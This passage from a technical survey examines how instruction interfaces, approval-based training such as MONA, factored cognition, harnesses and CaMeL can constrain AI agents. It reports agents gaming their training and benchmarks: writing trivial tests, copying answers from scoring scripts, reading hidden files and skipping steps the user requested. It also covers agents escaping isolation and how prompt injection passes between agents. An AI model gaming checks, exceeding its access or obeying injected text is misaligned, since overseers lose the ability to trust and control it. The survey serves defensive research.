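Farquhar and colleagues removed that link with a method called MONA. It trains each step only on that step's immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer gives this score without seeing what the step led to. Under MONA, the model had no incentive to hide the nationality, because a better decision in the second step did not increase the reward for the first.

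In another experiment, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write correct but very easy tests, often with the same answer each time, so almost any code would pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did much better on a separate set of good tests, which measured whether the code worked.

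Farquhar and colleagues also found that the problem could return when approval depended on outcomes. A reviewer who waits to see how a run ends and marks each step based on that result is again rewarding outcomes. Christiano's scheme avoids this because the reviewer rates an instruction from the registers alone.

MONA can't fix a single bad step that reviewers approve of, such as a reply that flatters the user. It also only removes the incentive that training would give a model to coordinate its steps, so a model that already had some other reason to coordinate them might still do so.

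The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano later founded, argues that breaking a neural network into simple parts is not enough to understand it. The parts must also be independent, because parts that look harmless might otherwise work together towards a bad outcome. Copies of one network may not be independent, since they share weights and so may share an implicit convention.

### From one controller to many copies

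Christiano made the interface part of ALBA, a 2016 proposal for training systems that become more capable than the people who oversee them. ALBA repeats two stages. In the first, called amplification, many copies of the current system answer questions together through terms and queries, which lets them handle harder questions than one copy can, though more slowly. In the second, the group reviews a new, faster system, which learns to choose actions the group approves of. The process starts with a human reviewer, and each round's new system supplies the copies for the next round.

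Ought's taxonomy describes a further stage called meta-execution, in which a group of copies uses the same interface to choose even a single instruction, by answering the question "What action should we take in context #1?" The copies receive a pointer to the context, so none of them has to read all of it at once. This might protect the system from inputs that would confuse or manipulate a copy that read them whole.

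*Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* criticises ALBA for covering only systems whose abilities come from learning, not from search or logic. It also argues that nobody has a mathematical model of human reasoning good enough to prove that amplification works, so the case for it depends on each part being plausible, which gives researchers little to act on.

Christiano replied that learning was already the main component of powerful AI and raised the hardest safety problems. He aimed for an argument from plausible assumptions backed by very good evidence, and didn't expect a formal proof.

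Another commenter doubted that any such evidence could be strong enough. A group of copies might reason well on every question people had tried and still go wrong on others, and philosophical questions have no known answers to check against. Christiano answered that the system would need to be competent and to help people stay in control while they did their own thinking, but would not have to reach the same conclusions as an ideal group of people. He compared it to a toaster, which its owner can sensibly rely on without a theory of how its designer thinks. The commenter remained unconvinced because the copies, unlike a toaster, would be doing the reasoning.

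### Trying it with people

Ought set out to test the underlying assumption directly. It called the idea factored cognition and described it as splitting the work on a hard question into small pieces for people "who don't know the big picture" (Ought, 2018). It built two prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork, in which people answered questions using nested workspaces and pointers.

The main experiment, which Ought (2020) published as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, from smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument counted as valid only if every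 step passed.

Judges who received only the main claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument and a pass mark chosen to limit false acceptances, the judges' combined verdict accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. It was correct for about 69% of the 49 claims.

Ought chose that pass mark after seeing the results, and other reasonable choices lowered accuracy to between 55% and 59%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Two layers did slightly better than one, but the experiment was too small to show that the difference was real.

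The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In one case, the judge accepted a false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which seems like fair evidence. The review mentioned elsewhere that one of them was a college graduate, but no short quotation made their age clear, so the judge's mistake was reasonable given what the judge had read.

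The expert who built the argument had read about 5,000 characters, while a judge might see 400. This breaks Christiano's rule that a reviewer must know everything the system knows. A controller in Christiano's interface would have seen only what the judge saw, because it works from the same registers as its reviewer. Either could notice that something was missing and examine more text, but judges had overlooked a gap in the evidence in eight of the nine wrongly accepted arguments that Ought studied closely.

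Ought had already described a broader version of this failure in its taxonomy, in which nobody makes a visible mistake but the whole computation goes wrong because nobody sees all of it. Ought suggested adding another command, Reflect, which turns the record of the whole run into a term that other copies can examine. It acknowledged that understanding a large computation through small views may be as hard as any problem the system was meant to solve.

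### Small errors over many steps

Errors that are rare at each step still add up over a long run, like the risks that a shield permits.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided this by checking every step separately. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves to solve. In each call, they gave a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, the general strategy, the current disk positions and the previous move, and it returned one move and the new positions. The disk positions meet both of Christiano's requirements because anyone can read them and they mean the same thing whatever the model does next.

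For each step, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these were more often wrong. The whole run finished without an error.

If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, an answer that must lead by k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

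With p = 0.99 and k = 3, about one step in a million goes wrong, so the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle is about 34%. Raising k to 4 increases that to 99%. Voting on longer stretches works much worse, because separate attempts at a hundred moves will rarely agree on all of them.

The formula also shows that voting makes things worse when the model is usually wrong on a step. If the model is right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it 2% of the time.

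In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two equal rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Most steps were easy, but the model got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time. Each call received only the current position, so later calls could not detect earlier mistakes. With this method, the model could not solve puzzles with more than 11 pieces on each side.

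To address this, they gave the model slightly more context. When several attempts at a step disagreed, the model worked out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and a vote among these longer attempts decided the step. A wrong move often led to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model could then correct the mistake. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves.

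In these experiments, models checked models with the strategy supplied, so the results don't measure how well people would do. But they suggest that the smallest steps aren't always the easiest to get right. Some moves are hard to assess without looking a little way ahead. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggled with largely different steps, which suggests that the reviewer should be a different model from the one it reviews.

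### What the reviewing costs

The depth-first search for a knapsack of ten items takes up to 10,231 instructions. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 28 hours to review the longest run.

Reviewers don't have to rate everything, because a network can learn to predict their ratings from a sample. The same situations also recur. In the list example, a reviewer who has approved the five rows of the table has approved the length calculation for every list, because the items stay behind pointers.

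Ought's Affable program reused people's earlier answers whenever the visible part of a question was the same (Ought, 2018). People used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. After they had worked through two small expressions, the program could evaluate all later ones by itself, including some whose evaluation never finishes. A developer checked what the program had learned by reading it as code.

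The saving depends on how often the same situations recur. Judging film reviews produces few repeats, and each new situation needs a new judgement. Networks also do much of their computation with internal numbers that no interface displays. In *Learning representations*, Christiano writes that approval should ideally apply "all the way down", including to these numbers. People would then have to rate the internal representations themselves, which he considered too expensive without further technical progress.

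End-to-end training has none of these drawbacks, and it can find methods that no reviewer would have approved. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its winning moves at first looked like a blunder to top players. A system trained on their approval of each move would probably not have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation of their method. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't follow, and they don't recommend it for today's systems, whose mistakes they consider limited in scale.

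## Do the same limits hold for language model agents?

A language model agent also acts through a list of instructions, which developers call tools. The limits on the sorting and knapsack controllers also apply to the agent if every tool takes arguments as narrow as those of Put or MoveVar. They mostly disappear once one tool can run code, because that tool's argument can be any program.

### Tools as instructions

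A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, presents the task, lists the tools, reads the model's reply and carries out any tool call in it. An office assistant might have three tools: read_calendar(day), add_event(day, title) and send_message(person, text). *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats the action interface as one of six parts of a harness, alongside observations, context, the control loop, stored state and checks on the results.

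Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, give a formula for how text becomes action. An encoder c turns the current state s into text for the model, and a decoder d turns the model's output y into an action. The probability that the agent takes action a is

Π(a | s) = Σ π(y | c(s)),

where π(y | c(s)) is the probability that the model writes y, and the sum covers every output that the decoder reads as a.

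Suppose the model writes "click(3)" with probability 0.5 and an equivalent JSON object (a common format for structured data) with probability 0.2. If the decoder accepts both, the agent clicks button 3 with probability 0.7. If an engineer changes the decoder to accept only JSON, the probability falls to 0.2, even though the weights are unchanged. The encoder also affects what the agent does, because the model replies differently to different text.

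In principle, a language model agent still has a policy table with one row for each text it might read. But even for texts of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows. That is too many to write out, so we can't prove anything about the agent by running it on every text.

Guarantees that come from the interface hold without the table. If the only tools are read_calendar and add_event, the agent can't delete an event, because no text it writes decodes to a deletion.

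### When one instruction can hold any program

The knapsack controller has six choices at each step. A shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, counts as a single tool, but its argument can be any text. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ strings of 100 printable characters. Most are not valid commands, but the rest include commands that copy files, contact other computers, or write and run a longer program. A very short list of tools can therefore allow almost any behaviour, as the Subleq computer's single instruction does.

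*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) studies agents that use shell commands as their native actions instead of predefined tools. Commands have a grammar, so an ordinary program can parse each one into a tree. Su and Wen compare these trees to find similar actions, which helps them work out which steps of a long run deserve credit in training. A reviewer could sort commands the same way, but the tree for "python fix.py" shows only that the agent is running a program called fix.py. By Rice's theorem, no method can determine what every such program will do.

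Free text leaves a similar gap. An agent whose only tool is send_message can only send messages, but a message can lead its reader to do anything the reader is able to do. If the reader is another agent with a shell, that includes running programs.

A designer can still set limits, but has to build them into the environment. The operating system can deny the agent's account access to certain files, cut off the network and end any command after a minute. "No command changes the payroll file" is then an invariant, like the knapsack's fixed weight limit. But the proof depends on the configuration of a whole computer instead of the code for five short instructions, and it fails if the isolation has a flaw. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned channel.

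Another option is to check code before it runs, as Linux does with eBPF programs. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a system in which a compiler checks each piece of model-written code and rejects it if it uses a capability the designer didn't grant. The error message goes back to the model, which tries again. The model can write any loops and conditions, but its code can use only the granted capabilities.

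### Letting the model write the control program

One practical reason to give a model a programming language is to let it handle long documents. GPT-5 can read 272,000 tokens at once, but on difficult tasks its accuracy falls well below that length. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) therefore keeps the document outside the model, as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only basic facts about the document, such as its length and first few words. It writes code, the session runs it, and the model receives the start of the printed output. This repeats until the code sets a variable called Final, which holds the answer.

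The code can also pass any piece of text to a new model call. A two-line loop can do this for every line of the document, whereas Christiano's Query instruction sent one question at a time.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 with and without these abilities, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls made from code:

| Method | Questions about code | Research across 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting | Comparing pairs |
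|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in one call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no further model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code and one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Code and up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The thousand documents totalled 6 to 11 million tokens, far too many for GPT-5 to read at once. Code alone still reached 88%. But it made labelling worse, because nearly every line needs a judgement about its meaning and code can only search for keywords.

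The drawback is that nobody can predict what a run will do. The median run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole text, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer pushed the average above that. With two levels of calls, labelling cost $1.10 per run on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, often wrote code with syntax errors, and its labelling score fell from 48% with one level of calls to 26% with two. Zhang and colleagues explain that errors inside the extra calls spoil the results those calls return. They leave runaway costs to future work.

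A model with a full programming language may also use it in ways the designer did not intend. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the model often solved a task directly in Python instead of breaking it into further calls. The experiments counted only model calls, so they left out the work done in Python, which made the comparison unfair. The paper therefore replaced Python with a workspace in which the model could cut up and join text but not compute.

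*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same name for a different design that is closer to Li and colleagues' interfaces. The model opens a call and returns from it using special markers in its vocabulary. The system keeps a stack of unfinished calls, and the model reads only the current call.

### Seven fixed operations

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, also keep the document outside the model, but they don't let the model write the control program. Their system, λ-RLM, has seven operations besides calling the model:

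- SPLIT cuts a text into k pieces.
- PEEK reads a chosen stretch of it.
- MAP applies the same step to every item in a list.
- FILTER keeps the items that pass a test.
- REDUCE combines a list into one result.
- CONCAT joins texts together.
- CROSS forms every pair from two lists.

The model reads a short extract and makes its only control decision, which is to pick one of six task types, such as "search" or "summarise". An ordinary program looks up the plan for that type and decides how finely to split the document. If the document has at most τ tokens, the model answers directly. Otherwise, the program splits it into k pieces, applies the same procedure to each piece and combines the results.

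This always ends, under two assumptions: the model finishes on any text that fits in its window, and every other operation always finishes and is deterministic. Each split makes the pieces shorter, so a document of n tokens needs at most

d = ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉

rounds of splitting, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. After d rounds there are kᵈ pieces. With one call for each piece and one to pick the task type, the model runs kᵈ + 1 times.

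With k = 2 and τ = 8,000, three rounds of splitting divide a document of 100,000 tokens into pieces of 12,500, which are still too long. A fourth round leaves 16 pieces of 6,250 tokens, so the model runs 17 times. This count is exact only for plans that use every piece and combine the results in ordinary code. Plans that discard pieces need fewer calls, while plans that use the model to combine results could need 15 more, one for each split.

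If we also assume that a longer input never costs less than a shorter one, processing the pieces costs at most (nk/τ) × C(τ), plus any cost of combining results, where C(τ) is the price of one call on τ tokens. In the example, this is the price of 25 calls, which we can calculate before the run starts.

Roy and colleagues also claim that when every piece must be right, accuracy falls only as a power of the document's length. Their bound doesn't support this, because the number of pieces grows in proportion to the length. If the model is right on each piece with probability 0.99, it gets all 16 pieces of a document right 85% of the time, but all 160 pieces of a document ten times as long only 20% of the time. When a question depends on only one piece, the document's length matters much less.

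A simple step limit can also guarantee that a run ends. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) proves that if every call finishes, an agent limited to n rounds stops within n rounds and costs at most n times its most expensive call. At one cent per round, 20 rounds cost at most 20 cents. But a step limit may stop the agent partway through its work, while λ-RLM calculates how many calls the whole document needs. The limit also gives little protection if a single call can run code that starts thousands of others.

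### Where free-form code did better

Roy and colleagues compared the two systems using nine models and four tasks. The fixed operations gave better results in 29 of the 36 comparisons and were faster in all of them:

| Task | Model writes code (average %) | Fixed operations (average %) | Speed-up | Models that did better with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | 26.6 | 36.8 | 3.5 times | 1 of 9 |
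| Labelling and counting | 40.0 | 54.4 | 3.7 times | 2 of 9 |
| Comparing pairs | 18.7 | 45.7 | 6.2 times | 0 of 9 |
| Questions about code | 37.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 times | 4 of 9 |

(These averages come from the nine models' individual results. The paper's own summary gives larger gains in accuracy, which those results do not support.)

Weak models gained the most from the fixed operations. The three weakest did better with them on every task, while the three strongest did so only half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model with fixed operations averaged 35.7%, about the same as a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote its own code (36.1%).

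Four of the seven losses were on questions about code. Llama-405B scored 62.1% on these with its own code and 55.7% with the fixed operations. Strong models read a codebase in several passes, went back to earlier files and split files at function boundaries, which none of the fixed plans could do.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of restricting the model, because λ-RLM also comes with plans written by people. Its plan for comparing pairs has the model label each item once and leaves the pairing to ordinary code. A model that wrote its own program could do the same if it came up with that plan. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 hints on how to break up a set of long reasoning problems, its score with free-form code rose from 50.6% to 65.6%. Some of λ-RLM's advantage probably comes from good plans, and that advantage may shrink as models get better at writing code.

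λ-RLM follows one of six plans whatever the document contains, so the gain in predictability doesn't depend on how good the model is. Its guarantee covers the steps of the run but not the answer, because the model still writes free text about each piece of the document.

### The same actions, presented differently

An agent's choices can change with how the harness presents the available actions, even when the actions themselves stay the same. Mu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on simple web tasks. Each observation was a JSON object with fields for the task, the state of the page and the available actions. They then changed only the presentation, keeping the actions, their effects, the rewards and the best decision in every situation the same.

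| Presentation | Situations where the top choice changed | Return | Mismatch | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | – | 0.423 | 0.015 | 85.0% |
| Actions shown as a list | 9.2% | 0.415 | 0.023 | 86.0% |
| Action codes shifted | 27.7% | 0.289 | 0.148 | 57.1% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0% | −0.046 | 0.484 | 19.2% |

The return is the model's success minus a penalty for departing from its behaviour before training, so it can be negative. Mu and colleagues prove that

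return = ceiling − mismatch.

The ceiling is the best return that any policy could get with that harness, and the mismatch is what this policy loses by making worse choices. In the table, return and mismatch add up to about 0.438 in every row because the ceiling is the same in each. Reversing the fields changed only the order in which the model read the facts, but it lowered the model's return by almost half a point.

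More training with the same harness can reduce only the mismatch, while a new harness can change both terms. Mu and colleagues added an instruction that makes two clicks at once, which raised the ceiling slightly. The trained model did worse with it at first, so a team that tested the instruction without further training would have rejected it. After further training with the new instruction, the model overtook a copy that had trained for just as long with the old harness.

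These results suggest that tests of an agent apply only to the model and harness tested together. The hard limits still held after the reordering, since the agent could take only the actions on its menu, but the record of which actions it tended to choose became nearly useless. After a change like this, a reviewer could rebuild the knapsack controller's table in under a second, but would have to rerun the tests for a language model.

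A small model with narrow training is probably an extreme case. Mu and colleagues also ran a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, in five existing harnesses for programming agents, without further training. Its success rate on a set of command-line tasks ranged from 47.9% to 64.1%. The harnesses differ in their tools and control logic as well as in presentation. One reason for the spread is that some harnesses require more decisions than others. The lowest- and highest-scoring harnesses had a similar mismatch per decision, but the model made nearly three times as many calls in the lowest-scoring one, so more losses accumulated.

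### From purpose-built tools to a shell

In 2024, results from SWE-agent, a system for fixing software bugs, made a strong case for designing tools specifically for language models. Guo and colleagues recount that a redesigned interface substantially improved its performance on real software problems with the same model. A successor, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a shell.

In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shell such as Bash is also enough for office work. One of their two benchmarks simulates a software company, with 174 tasks that involve shared files, chat and simulated coworkers. The other has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. They compared the shell with a catalogue of typed tools, which have fixed names and argument formats, and with programs that could act only through that catalogue.

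| Interface | Software company: Opus 4.8 | Software company: GPT-5.5 | Professional work: Opus 4.8 | Professional work: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs limited to the typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |

The shell raised scores by 22 to 25 percentage points in the software company and by 5 to 7 in professional work. It was also cheaper. For Opus 4.8, the average software company task cost $0.37 with the shell and $1.20 with typed tools.

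The programs in the second row could use loops and conditions, but mostly scored about the same as single tool calls. That suggests the shell helped mainly by letting agents do things the catalogue didn't cover. Mak and colleagues had to write the 60 tools for the software company themselves, and a fuller catalogue might have narrowed the gap. The restricted programs also failed more often. In the software company, 65% ran successfully, compared with 92% of shell commands.

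The same freedom let agents take shortcuts. During development, some agents with a shell found the benchmark's scoring scripts in a public repository and copied the answers. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. Mak and colleagues blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the reported runs. None of the typed tools was designed for either shortcut, but when agents had a shell, the researchers had to find and block each one.

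*MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, describes a milder case. Agents with a newly added shell and no guidance tended to work out the answer in the shell and stop, without carrying out the on-screen steps the user had asked for.

Mak and colleagues recommend giving an agent a shell if its owner can isolate whatever the agent runs, and limiting its programs to a catalogue if security or compliance rules require that.

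### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Agents read emails, web pages and files that strangers may have written. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in such text, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user. Giving the agent only a few tools doesn't prevent this. If it can send email, injected text may get it to send a message the user didn't want.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates deciding what to do from reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes its three parts:

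- A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
- A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or a summary.
- An interpreter, written in ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches permissions to each value, which record where the value came from and how the program may use it.

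Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to Julie. The planning model writes a program that fetches the notes, has the second model summarise them, and sends the result to Julie. If the notes contain the sentence "also send this to Ruth", the program doesn't change, because the planning model never reads them. The sentence can affect only the wording of the summary.

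An attacker can still do harm by changing a value. If the program takes the recipient's address from the notes, a false address could send the summary to the wrong person. The permissions are meant to stop this. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "send private data only to people who are allowed to read it".

The program and the policy together work like an instruction set written for a single request. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. This guarantee limits what attackers can do, but it doesn't prevent the planning model from writing a bad program. Information can also leak through permitted steps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a loop that contacts a website a secret number of times, which reveals the number to whoever runs the site.

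### What the separation costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL succeeds on 67% of these tasks.

Later tests used teams of agents in which one agent assigns work to the others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave every agent on a team its own copy of CaMeL. On a set of professional tasks, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing it, so the researchers had to describe every tool's output format in advance.

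On a version of AgentDojo for teams, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the reduction came from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had little room to improve the strongest models' results on this test. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the test uses fixed attacks, and that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model tested.

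Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. One agent treats a piece of text as data, then includes it in a request to a second agent, whose planner treats requests as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any team of two or more agents has this weakness if it has a source of untrusted data and its agents can freely pass results on. Components that each meet their own specification can still fail as a group, as Ramadge and Wonham's supervisors can. Sending instructions and data through separate channels, which the interpreter kept apart, stopped all the attacks but lowered success on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

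*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL in which turning on the policy checks blocked every attack but made the agent far less useful. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without policies but found very few successful attacks. The two results are compatible if the 141 attacks aimed to change the data rather than the plan, since the policies are meant to catch attacks on the data.

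In one task in the new runs, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, with a branch for each tool. Like Papazov and colleagues' universal interpreter, the loop was a fixed program that ran programs written by others. With the policy checks off, an attacker who could edit the file could therefore choose the agent's actions without changing the loop.
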